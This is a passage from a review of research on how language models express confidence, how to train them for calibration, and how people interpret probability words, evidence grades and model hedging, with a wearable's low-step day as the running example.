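Many products use words such as "likely" instead of percentages, and a model may not use these words as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical meanings that people give to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such expressions, and calculated which numerical values would best predict whether its answers were right:

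| Expression | People's meaning | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Answers labelled "I think" were correct more often than answers labelled "very likely", so the order of the labels is as odd as their values. A person who reads "very likely" as 85 per cent would trust those answers far too much.

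Nobody asked GPT-4o what the expressions mean, so the fitted values are not its own definitions. The values also look rough. It is hard to believe that "likely" means exactly 0, and several expressions have identical values, which suggests that the researchers had few examples of each. The prompt also supplied a list of expressions, so GPT-4o might use different ones without that list.

Duan and colleagues scored models' answers by how confident people take their wording to be. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where more confident wording tended to accompany wrong answers (AUROC 0.41). Replacing the human values with fitted ones raised the AUROC to about 0.6. A developer could therefore use a table of fitted values to correct for a model's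 wording, but would need questions with known answers to build it. Ulmer and colleagues found that the match between confident or hedged wording and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed, depending on the model and the conversation.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model to state better numbers by including them in its reward. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, then subtracts a Brier penalty based on the stated confidence q. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

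p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so it also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of penalty matters. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, a model that is right half the time and says so would average 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

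*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while adding the Brier penalty substantially improved it and kept accuracy high. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that another training method cut the calibration error from 0.176 to 0.097 on the kinds of questions covered in training, when the researchers averaged stated confidence over several matching answers. On other kinds of questions, the error fell from 0.305 to 0.182, which is still large.

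Even perfect calibration would not stop a model from naming an unsupported cause. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the probability that stress caused the low-step day is about 8 per cent. A model that names stress and states 8 per cent has an expected reward of 0.08² = 0.0064. If "cause unknown" earns 0, naming stress is still slightly better. The reward strongly discourages a label of 70 per cent, which would lower the expected reward to −0.38, but it does not discourage naming stress. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose does, because it scores a wrong answer lower than "I don't know".

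### Can models tell when the material is sufficient?

An evidence-adequacy label requires a judgement about the material rather than the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context C as sufficient for a question Q if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. Applying this definition does not require knowing the right answer, and the context can be sufficient even if it contains a mistake.

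The word "plausible" could mislead a careless rater here, because stress is a plausible reason for a quiet day. Joren and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring enough information for a definitive answer. For example, a text containing only the fact that Ali lives in Paris is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. By the same standard, the low-step record is enough to answer "how far below normal was the step count?" but not "why?", because stress, illness and a long journey could each explain it.

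Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, correctly judged whether the context was sufficient in 93 per cent of 115 hand-labelled cases. Yet when the context was insufficient, large models of that period often gave wrong answers instead of declining. They also answered correctly in 35 to 62 per cent of such cases, partly from what they already knew.

Later work shows that the judgement is harder when evidence is misleading or contradictory than when it is absent. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question and told them to answer or abstain. In the misleading condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one, and the instruction to abstain failed. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that similar instructions work well when evidence is missing but not when it misleads. *Where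 Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in one fact-checking contest scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. For sensor data, this suggests that a model may notice an absent mood report more reliably than an impossible figure such as 25.67 hours of sleep.

### Confidence that rises with irrelevant evidence

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence depends on having the right evidence or merely on the amount of it. The researchers asked models to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and measured confidence as the probability of answering. Some questions required three facts in sequence, each from a different paragraph. When the researchers removed a paragraph, they replaced it with an irrelevant one to keep the length constant.

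An untrained model given the first two of the three paragraphs it needed had a confidence of 0.71 but answered correctly only 6 per cent of the time. The two paragraphs were relevant, but the answer also depended on the third. Sensor data can lead to the same overconfidence, since a full set of step, sleep and location readings may all concern the day in question without showing why the person stayed in.

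The researchers then trained the models with a method called SuffiCE. For each combination of question and evidence, a model answers ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes its target confidence. In the three-paragraph example, the trained model's confidence was 0.16 until it received the last paragraph. Across models and tests, the Brier score fell by 20 to 60 per cent. For a 9-billion-parameter model on medical questions, it fell from 0.268 to 0.107. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence achieved most of that gain, lowering the score to 0.134, but rescaling cannot change which cases receive higher confidence.

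In a case about a newborn with a bowel obstruction, training made the model less overconfident but did not fully correct it. Given only the medical history, the model got the diagnosis right in 20 per cent of attempts, while its confidence was 0.96 before training and 0.50 afterwards. When a biopsy settled the diagnosis, its confidence after training rose to 0.97 and every attempt was right.

SuffiCE defines sufficiency by how often a model succeeds, so its number is closer to a confidence label than to the judgement Joren and colleagues describe. It also needs an answer key for training, so a developer could use it for questions about totals and trends, but not for questions about causes that nobody recorded.

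### A test with missing medical data

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) describes the closest test to explaining a sensor record with gaps. It used complete records from 307 people with mild memory or thinking problems. A prediction model estimated each person's risk of developing Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly sources of data: MRI scans, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype. Four language models then explained the predictions for 40 of these people, producing 51,200 reports.

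To see whether the language expressed appropriate doubt, Kamalov mapped the confidence wording to four levels and correlated it with the prediction model's own uncertainty. A negative correlation is the right direction, because confidence should fall as uncertainty rises:

| What the prompt supplied | Three open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No statement that sources were missing | −0.43 | +0.17 |
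| Names of the missing sources | −0.18 | +0.75 |
| A fixed template with a field for missing sources | −0.36 | −0.53 |
| The template, plus automatic checking and revision | −0.33 | −0.69 |

The open-weight models' confidence moved in the right direction under every prompt, but only moderately. For Sonnet, the correlation was strong but in the wrong direction when the missing sources were named without a template. Adding the template reversed the correlation, so the form of the report mattered more than the information that data were missing.

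These figures track the prediction model's uncertainty, not the number of missing sources, so they do not directly show whether confidence falls as sources disappear. The prompts also included that uncertainty as a number, so a negative correlation could mean that the language model put the number into words without judging the evidence itself.

The study tested more directly whether reports mentioned missing data. When the prompt did not say that anything was missing, the open-weight models acknowledged 48 per cent of the absent sources. When the prompt named the missing sources, this rose to 88 per cent. But with this reminder, small models sometimes said data was missing from complete records, which never happened with the template. A product could avoid both errors by having a program fill in the list of missing data.

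Stating whether a missing source mattered was much harder. Kamalov could check these statements by restoring the hidden data and seeing whether the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points. Without automatic checking, 27 to 41 per cent of the open-weight models' statements were right. With checking, Sonnet reached 99.9 per cent, but the checking program used the restored data to correct it. That correction would not be possible in a real clinic, or for a watch that missed six hours of readings, because there would be no hidden data to restore.

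### Why nobody can score a causal claim

Every measure of a confidence label's accuracy, including ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, requires knowing whether each claim was true. For a claim like "stress kept you from your normal routine", this is usually unknown.

A product could partly check the labels by asking the person "were you stressed today?" and comparing the replies with the model's confidence that the person was stressed. To estimate the accuracy of claims marked 70 per cent to within about 10 points, it would need about 80 days on which the model gave that label and the person answered (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81). The answered days would also have to resemble the unanswered ones, which is doubtful if people skip the question when they are busy or ill.

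Even if a person confirms that they were stressed, stress may not be why they walked less. That depends on how much they would have walked without the stress, which nobody observes. People can report what they think the reason was, which is valuable evidence, but they may be wrong. An experiment that reduced stress for some people and not for others could estimate the average effect of stress on walking, but it could not determine why one person walked less on a particular Tuesday.

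A developer might instead calibrate the model on claims that a program can check, such as changes in steps and sleep, then show the same kind of percentage beside causes. This is dangerous because, as the ten-claim example shows, a model's overall calibration can look excellent even when its confidence in the causes has no support. That can happen if the model is right about nearly all the step counts and wrong about nearly all the causes.

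### Two labels on the low-step day

A program can count coverage. The explanation that blamed stress for the low-step day could have both kinds of label:

> *Confidence that stress was the cause: 70%.*
>
> *Data available: step count, yes; sleep, yes; phone, 18 of 24 hours; mood report, none.*

Anyone with the record can check the data line, but the program that produces it has to count the right thing. A watch on its charger records no steps, so the line should give the number of hours the person wore the watch instead of "step count, yes". If the software fills gaps with average values, the program has to count the hours first. In Kamalov's study, 12 to 23 per cent of the credit for the prediction model's output went to sources it had never received, because the model used the substitute values as if they were real data.

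Even a correct count can mislead readers about causes. Six more hours of phone data would not by themselves support the claim about stress. A day with almost no sensor data but a note reading "in bed with flu" provides better evidence for a cause than a day with every reading and no note.

An adequacy label therefore has to grade the evidence for each claim, not the record as a whole. A developer could write down in advance what each kind of claim requires. A claim that steps dropped requires the day's count and the person's usual count. A claim about feeling stressed requires the person's own report, and a claim about a cause requires some record of the reason. On the low-step day, the program would mark the drop as supported and the cause as "not recorded", no matter how many hours of phone data it had. Choosing the rules takes judgement, but people can check the grades against the record,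 as Joren and colleagues did with their 115 cases. This check doesn't require knowing why the person stayed in.

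## How people read probability words and ratings of evidence

An accurate label still misleads a reader who interprets its words differently from the writer. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and health agencies have long labelled their claims, and psychologists have tested how thousands of people read probability words and grades of evidence.

### How likely is "possible"?

People attach very different numbers to the same probability word. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, the numbers for "possible" ranged from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. One user could therefore read "stress is a possible cause" as meaning that stress is an unlikely cause, and another that it is a very likely one.

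Readers also take a probability word to mean a higher chance when the event it describes is common or serious. For example, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. One likely reason is that speakers often soften bad news out of tact, and listeners correct for it. A user who makes the same correction when a model reports a "possible heart problem" could overestimate the probability, because the model may not have softened its wording.

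Probability words can also sound like advice. Collins and Mandel, in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that these words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while the opposite is true of numbers. A wearer might take "you are possibly run down" as a suggestion to rest.

Ulmer and colleagues point out that people treat multiples of five as approximations and other numbers as exact. By that logic, "73%" would imply a precision that a model explaining a quiet day does not have, so "70%" would be more honest.

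### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tries to fix the meaning of its uncertainty terms in advance. It uses two scales. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines judgements of how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. The likelihood scale gives the probability of an event or result in seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (above 99 per cent). The names are confusing here because the panel's "confidence" is close to an evidence-adequacy label, while its "likelihood" works as a confidence label.

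Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the likelihood scale on 223 people at the University of Illinois. The participants read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability that its authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, and some could also open the panel's table of meanings at any time. The rest saw a numerical range beside each word in the sentence itself. The table below combines the first two groups under "words only":

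| Phrase | Panel's meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Putting ranges in the sentences reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's limits from 53 to 41 per cent. The table of meanings also helped, but less.

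People may have understood "very unlikely" better than their answers suggest. The researchers rewrote four sentences to get enough for each phrase. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" ended up with a double negative, such as one saying it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Someone who missed the "not" would have given a high number.

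*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) found the same pattern in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the phrases as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's news report on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 per cent of people overall read the phrases as the IPCC meant them, and 40 per cent did when they also saw the numbers. For "very likely", the share rose from 19 to 37 per cent.

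Most estimates therefore fell outside the stated range even when the sentence included it. A reader who sees "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answers 75 per cent is probably judging the claim rather than interpreting the label. People reading about their own day would have even more reason to do this, since they usually already have an opinion about it.

Budescu also argues that the panel chose the wrong limits, because people ordinarily use "very likely" and "very unlikely" for much wider ranges. He and his colleagues derived new limits from American answers and applied them to answers from Australia and Britain. About 40 per cent of estimates fell within the new limits, compared with 26 per cent for the panel's. Some of that gain arises because wider ranges include more answers. Still, a developer who has to define "likely" for users would do better to start from what people already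 mean by it.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts also separate the probability of a claim from their confidence in the judgement behind it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) divide this confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much new information might change the estimate.

The illustrative figures for the low-step day show why the last part matters. They gave a probability of 39 per cent that the person was stressed, or odds of about 0.64. Suppose that the person now fills in the missing mood report. Suppose also that a report of stress is six times as likely on a stressed day as on another day, and a report of no stress is six times as likely on an unstressed one. Then

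after a report of stress: odds = 0.64 × 6 ≈ 3.8, probability ≈ 79 per cent

after a report of no stress: odds = 0.64 / 6 ≈ 0.11, probability ≈ 10 per cent.

The answer to one question would move the estimate by 30 or 40 percentage points, so it makes sense to ask it before explaining anything. But a quick question would do little to change a forecast of 39 per cent based on years of step counts. The reader cannot tell from the percentage alone which case applies.

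Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether readers can use the distinction between probability and confidence. In their first survey experiment, each of the three parts separately affected how national security professionals evaluated decisions. These professionals work with such reports regularly, so the result does not show that users of a health app would keep probability and confidence separate.

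Even professional analysts sometimes confuse probability with confidence. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, cites earlier work in which American analysts used probability words to express how confident they were in their conclusions. When a writer uses one word for both judgements, the reader cannot separate them. Dhami also reports that Canadian analysts avoided numbers because they found probabilities hard to calculate when knowledge was lacking, worried about false precision, and feared that managers would use the numbers to grade their work, for instance with Brier scores. Developers have a reason to want numbers because they can be scored in this way.

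Budescu and colleagues suggested expressing both judgements at once by adjusting the width of the range. In their example, "likely (66%–85%)" would mark a less settled finding than "likely (80%–90%)". Their readers gave narrower ranges of their own when the sentences did. For "very likely", the readers' ranges averaged 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 when the sentences used the panel's wider ranges. But readers can't tell from a range why it is wide. A wearer who sees "10% to 80%" beside a claim about stress would learn that the estimate is poor, but not that a mood report is missing.

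### Trials of evidence labels in public health

Medical reviewers use a standard system called GRADE to rate the quality of the evidence for a treatment's effect from very low to high. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, tested such ratings in two randomised trials with American adults. Participants saw a graphic that put the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission at 16 per cent without eye protection and 5.5 per cent with it. The researchers changed only the stated quality of the evidence.

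In the first trial, with 949 people, those who read a "low" label trusted the information less than those who read a "high" one. They also thought eye protection less effective and were less inclined to wear it. The differences were 0.39 standard deviations for trust, 0.27 for effectiveness and 0.18 for intention. Whether the label said "quality" or "certainty" made no difference to these answers.

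The second trial, with 1,191 people, added a version without any label. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | "Low" | No label | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Perceived effectiveness of eye protection | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Intention to wear it | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

Answers about trust and effectiveness were clearly higher without a label than with a "low" label, and not reliably different from those with a "high" label. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were of high quality. The averages fit a slightly weaker conclusion, since the answers without a label lie about two thirds of the way from "low" to "high". The researchers also suggest that readers may start from a neutral assumption but react more strongly when told that evidence is of low quality than when told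 that it is of high quality. Either way, leaving out a "low" label makes weak evidence look better than it is.

The word "low" had a small effect. Readers who saw it still rated their trust just above the middle of the scale, less than half a point below readers who saw no label. In the second trial, readers' intentions barely changed. If an evidence-adequacy label on the low-step day worked the same way, many people who read "inadequate" would still partly believe that stress had kept them at home.

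*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test in Britain with another claim, the share of people testing positive for COVID-19 who would die. The three studies had 6,489 participants. In the last study, a "low" label reduced trust by 0.31 of a standard deviation compared with no label, and willingness to use the figure in decisions by 0.28. A "high" label raised trust by only 0.16, which could have been chance, and had no effect on willingness to use the figure.

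Participants who read that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low" reacted much like those who read that it was "low". This is a problem for label designers, because "the evidence is weak" and "nobody has checked the evidence" call for different responses. Similarly, a reader may take "cause not recorded" on the low-step day as a sign that stress was not the cause, when the record doesn't show whether it was.

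Giving a reason for the grade, such as disagreement between experts or a lack of data, made no detectable difference either. The researchers suggest that a national death rate may be too abstract for readers to care about the reason. A reason may be more useful to a wearer, who can act on "the mood report is missing", but these trials did not test that.

These studies all measured attitudes, but *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) measured whether people understood the label. In parallel trials in Norway and the United States, 995 people read a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19. Some versions described the quality of the evidence in GRADE's formal wording, some used plain phrases such as "not very confident", and some left it out.

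The participants then chose how sure one could be about the effect. The right answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". In the United States, 21 per cent chose it without any wording about certainty, 33 per cent with GRADE's wording and 37 per cent with the plain version. Only the plain version was clearly better than no wording, and most of its readers still chose a wrong answer. It helped more with a simpler point, raising from 67 to 89 per cent the share who agreed that not enough was known to be sure. In Norway, the effect on the first question was smaller and could have been due to chance, and about four in five people agreed with the simpler statement without any such wording.

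In the United States, adding a margin of error to the plain wording reduced the share of people who correctly judged how certain the evidence was from 37 to 28 per cent, and more people thought it was very uncertain. Across both countries, nearly three quarters of those who saw a margin of error misread it. A product that shows a percentage, a range and an evidence grade beside one sentence may therefore give users a less accurate idea of how certain the evidence is than the grade alone would.

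### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Organisations often leave uncertainty out because they fear that readers will stop believing them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, using short news-style texts on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some texts gave only a figure. Others added a numerical range, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the combined effects, in standard deviations, compared with the figure alone:

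| | Statement in words | Numerical range |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the figure | +0.88 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.03 |

The range reduced trust in the figure only slightly, and trust in the source hardly at all. Comparing it with the phrase "somewhat higher or lower" slightly favours numbers, because a range also shows readers how small the error is. In the first experiment, the range ran from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed people, about 5 per cent either side of the estimate. The phrase sets no such limit, so it is reasonable for readers to trust the figure less when they see it.

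But halving or doubling the range did not change how uncertain readers thought the figure was. In another experiment, the text stated that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range "from 17,000 to 215,000" did not lower trust in the figure, but writing the same range as "±99,000" did. People in the climate experiment could reproduce a range when asked for one, but that doesn't mean readers use its width when they judge a claim.

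Readers who saw the lightly hedged figure "an estimated 116,000" found it no more uncertain than readers who saw "116,000". If explanations of sensor data work the same way, changing "your stress score" to "your estimated stress score" would give the developer some protection but would not make users see the score as less certain.

van der Bles and colleagues also ran a field experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered a short survey. Adding a range to the unemployment rate (3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%") made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not change trust in it or in the statisticians. Later, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found in a survey experiment with 10,519 people that a range may slightly lower trust in a COVID-19 statistic but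 does not affect trust in its source.

These averages combine readers who reacted in opposite ways. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as the opposite.

Admitting uncertainty can also protect trust later. In an experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues, stating a confidence interval for a hypothetical vaccine did not reduce people's belief in the statistics or their intention to take it. When the results then turned out worse than expected but within the interval, people who had been shown the interval lost less confidence in the vaccine. A health app could benefit similarly, because its users will sometimes know that its explanation of their day was wrong.

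### From expert bodies to machine-written explanations

The findings about ordinary language should carry over best to labels written by models. Readers will still interpret "possible" differently when a model writes it, so a number beside the word should help if the number is accurate. An inaccurate number would only make the error clearer. The tests of GPT-4o's wording showed that a model can use "very likely" for answers that are usually wrong.

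The assumption that unlabelled evidence is fairly good probably carries over too. If a product labels only some of its claims, readers may take the rest as sound, so the assumption affects which sentences a developer should label. However, the 2022 studies by Schneider and colleagues did not name a source for the information. The researchers also warn that people who are used to seeing quality labels might treat a missing one as a bad sign. Users of an app that grades every sentence might come to do the same.

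Other differences make the effect harder to predict. When the climate panel or a GRADE reviewer calls a finding "uncertain", experts have examined the evidence and put their reputations behind the grade. A model may grade its own guess as it writes it, and a reader who sees "inadequate" can't tell how much work went into that grade. The participants in these trials also saw a label only once. A watch could show one every morning, and people may stop noticing a warning that almost never changes.

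People can check some explanations of their own sensor data against memory, which they can't do with public statistics such as a national death rate. Most people can remember whether they felt stressed yesterday, and some will ignore the uncertainty label and judge the explanation for themselves. They have much less to go on when the claim is about deep sleep or the state of their heart, so the label may matter more for such claims.

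The largest gap is that most of the experiments measured only how much people trusted a single figure or recommendation. In the public health trials, the evidence stayed the same while the label changed. Labeling the low-step day is harder, because the label should lower belief in the sentence about stress without lowering belief in the 2,100 steps beside it.

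## Experiments on readers shown a model's uncertainty

Researchers have mostly used factual questions with known answers to test whether a model's expressions of doubt make readers more selective. They measure up to five outcomes: how much readers trust the model, how often they agree with it, how often they agree when it is wrong (overreliance), whether they check its answers elsewhere, and how often their own final answers are right.

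### First-person and impersonal doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and a fourth saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the web. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

In two of the groups, half of the AI answers began with an expression of doubt. One group read first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other read impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

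| Outcome | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Confidence in its answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Agreement with its answers | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Reported searching the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

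(Agreement in the last column is how often people reached the same answer without seeing it.)

First-person doubt reliably made readers less likely to agree with the AI's answers, less confident in them and less willing to use the system. It also raised readers' accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal doubt had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate and the fastest. First-person doubt therefore mainly undid harm caused by the AI answers, and that harm was large because half of the answers were wrong.

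One likely reason the randomly placed hedges improved accuracy is that they led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of unhedged answers. A search tends to confirm a right answer and correct a wrong one, even if the hedge that prompted it gave no information about whether the answer was right.

Participants also explained the system's uncertainty differently depending on the wording. In the first-person group, 21 per cent named the system's own limitations, compared with 7 per cent of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. The evidence-adequacy label for the low-step day, "Cause not recorded", is also impersonal, so readers might take it as a remark about the data and keep trusting the model's guess.

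### Less trust or better judgement?

To tell better judgement from a general drop in trust, researchers have to report agreement separately for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did so in an exploratory analysis, which gives these rates of agreement:

| Group and wording | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% |
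| First-person group, answer with doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Doubt expressed in the first person lowered readers' agreement with wrong answers by 8.4 points and with right answers by 3.0. Doubt expressed impersonally lowered agreement by 15.2 and 11.7 points, so most of its effect was to make readers agree less whether the answer was right or wrong.

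Whether such a drop helps depends on how often the model is right. If r is the share of the model's answers that are right, H the share of right answers that readers accept, and F the share of wrong answers they accept, then for yes-or-no questions

reader's accuracy = r · H + (1 − r) · (1 − F).

When r is one half, accuracy equals ½ + (H − F)/2, so lowering H and F by the same amount doesn't change it. Accuracy improves only if readers get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, lowering H and F equally reduces accuracy. With the changes measured for impersonal doubt, accuracy would fall by 0.9 × 11.7 − 0.1 × 15.2, or about 9 points. It would stay the same only if the model were right 57 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent for first-person doubt.

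These break-even points are rough because the underlying estimates have wide margins of error. They also compare hedged and unhedged answers within a group. When Kim and colleagues instead made the comparison with people who never saw doubt, they found no loss on right answers. But a product that hedged at random would probably do harm if its model were usually right, and one that hedged mostly when it was wrong would do much better than these figures suggest.

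### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers'

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty ordinary prose conveys. Their two main experiments had 301 participants. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to participants.

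In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities helped identify doubtful answers, but the explanations conveyed very little of that information. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, so readers would probably overestimate by less on a typical set.

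In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty. The researchers also varied length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while statements giving only an answer and its certainty had about 9. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the answer-only statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

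This length effect is a problem for explanations of sensor data. Two more sentences about how stress affects energy would lengthen the account of the low-step day without adding evidence about that day. If readers reacted as they did in this experiment, those sentences would offset part of a label's effect.

Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Each question had appeared with every wording, so they kept only the judgments in which the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" beside an answer with low model confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. The result is promising, but the participants had seen matched and mismatched wording mixed together, which made the wording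 mostly uninformative. People who used a product with consistently matched wording might learn to rely on it more, or might stop noticing it.

Matched wording did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful can help someone decide whether to act on it, even if they don't know a better one, but the experiment did not measure that benefit.

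### Moderate doubt in a word game

In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) gave 156 people simulated model advice that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty in Codenames, a word-guessing game. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than low or high uncertainty, whether the model was accurate or not.

The better performance counts in favour of medium uncertainty, but the higher trust is harder to interpret. Wording that raises trust in an inaccurate adviser would increase overreliance wherever people cannot see whether the advice was right. People soon discover a wrong guess in a game, but someone who reads that stress caused a quiet day may never find out that the explanation was wrong.

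### Marks on answers, reasoning steps and words

All these experiments attached one expression of doubt to a whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether marking smaller parts works better. They gave 192 people, 48 in each of four groups, eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. All groups read the same answers and could open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different forms:

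- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one percentage, which the model had stated for its own answer.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Single words:** red shading marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, with darker red for lower probabilities.

The researchers screened for people with a degree and no medical job. The table gives the estimates from their main statistical models, with agreement also split by whether the model was right:

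| Outcome | No marks | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreement when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreement when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Confidence in its answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
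| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word-level uncertainty marks raised people's agreement with the model by 5.6 points, although a warning should lower it. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so people accepted more answers overall but got no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Marks on the whole answer and on reasoning steps left agreement about the same but made people less confident in their own answers. No form of marking changed people's confidence in the model or improved accuracy.

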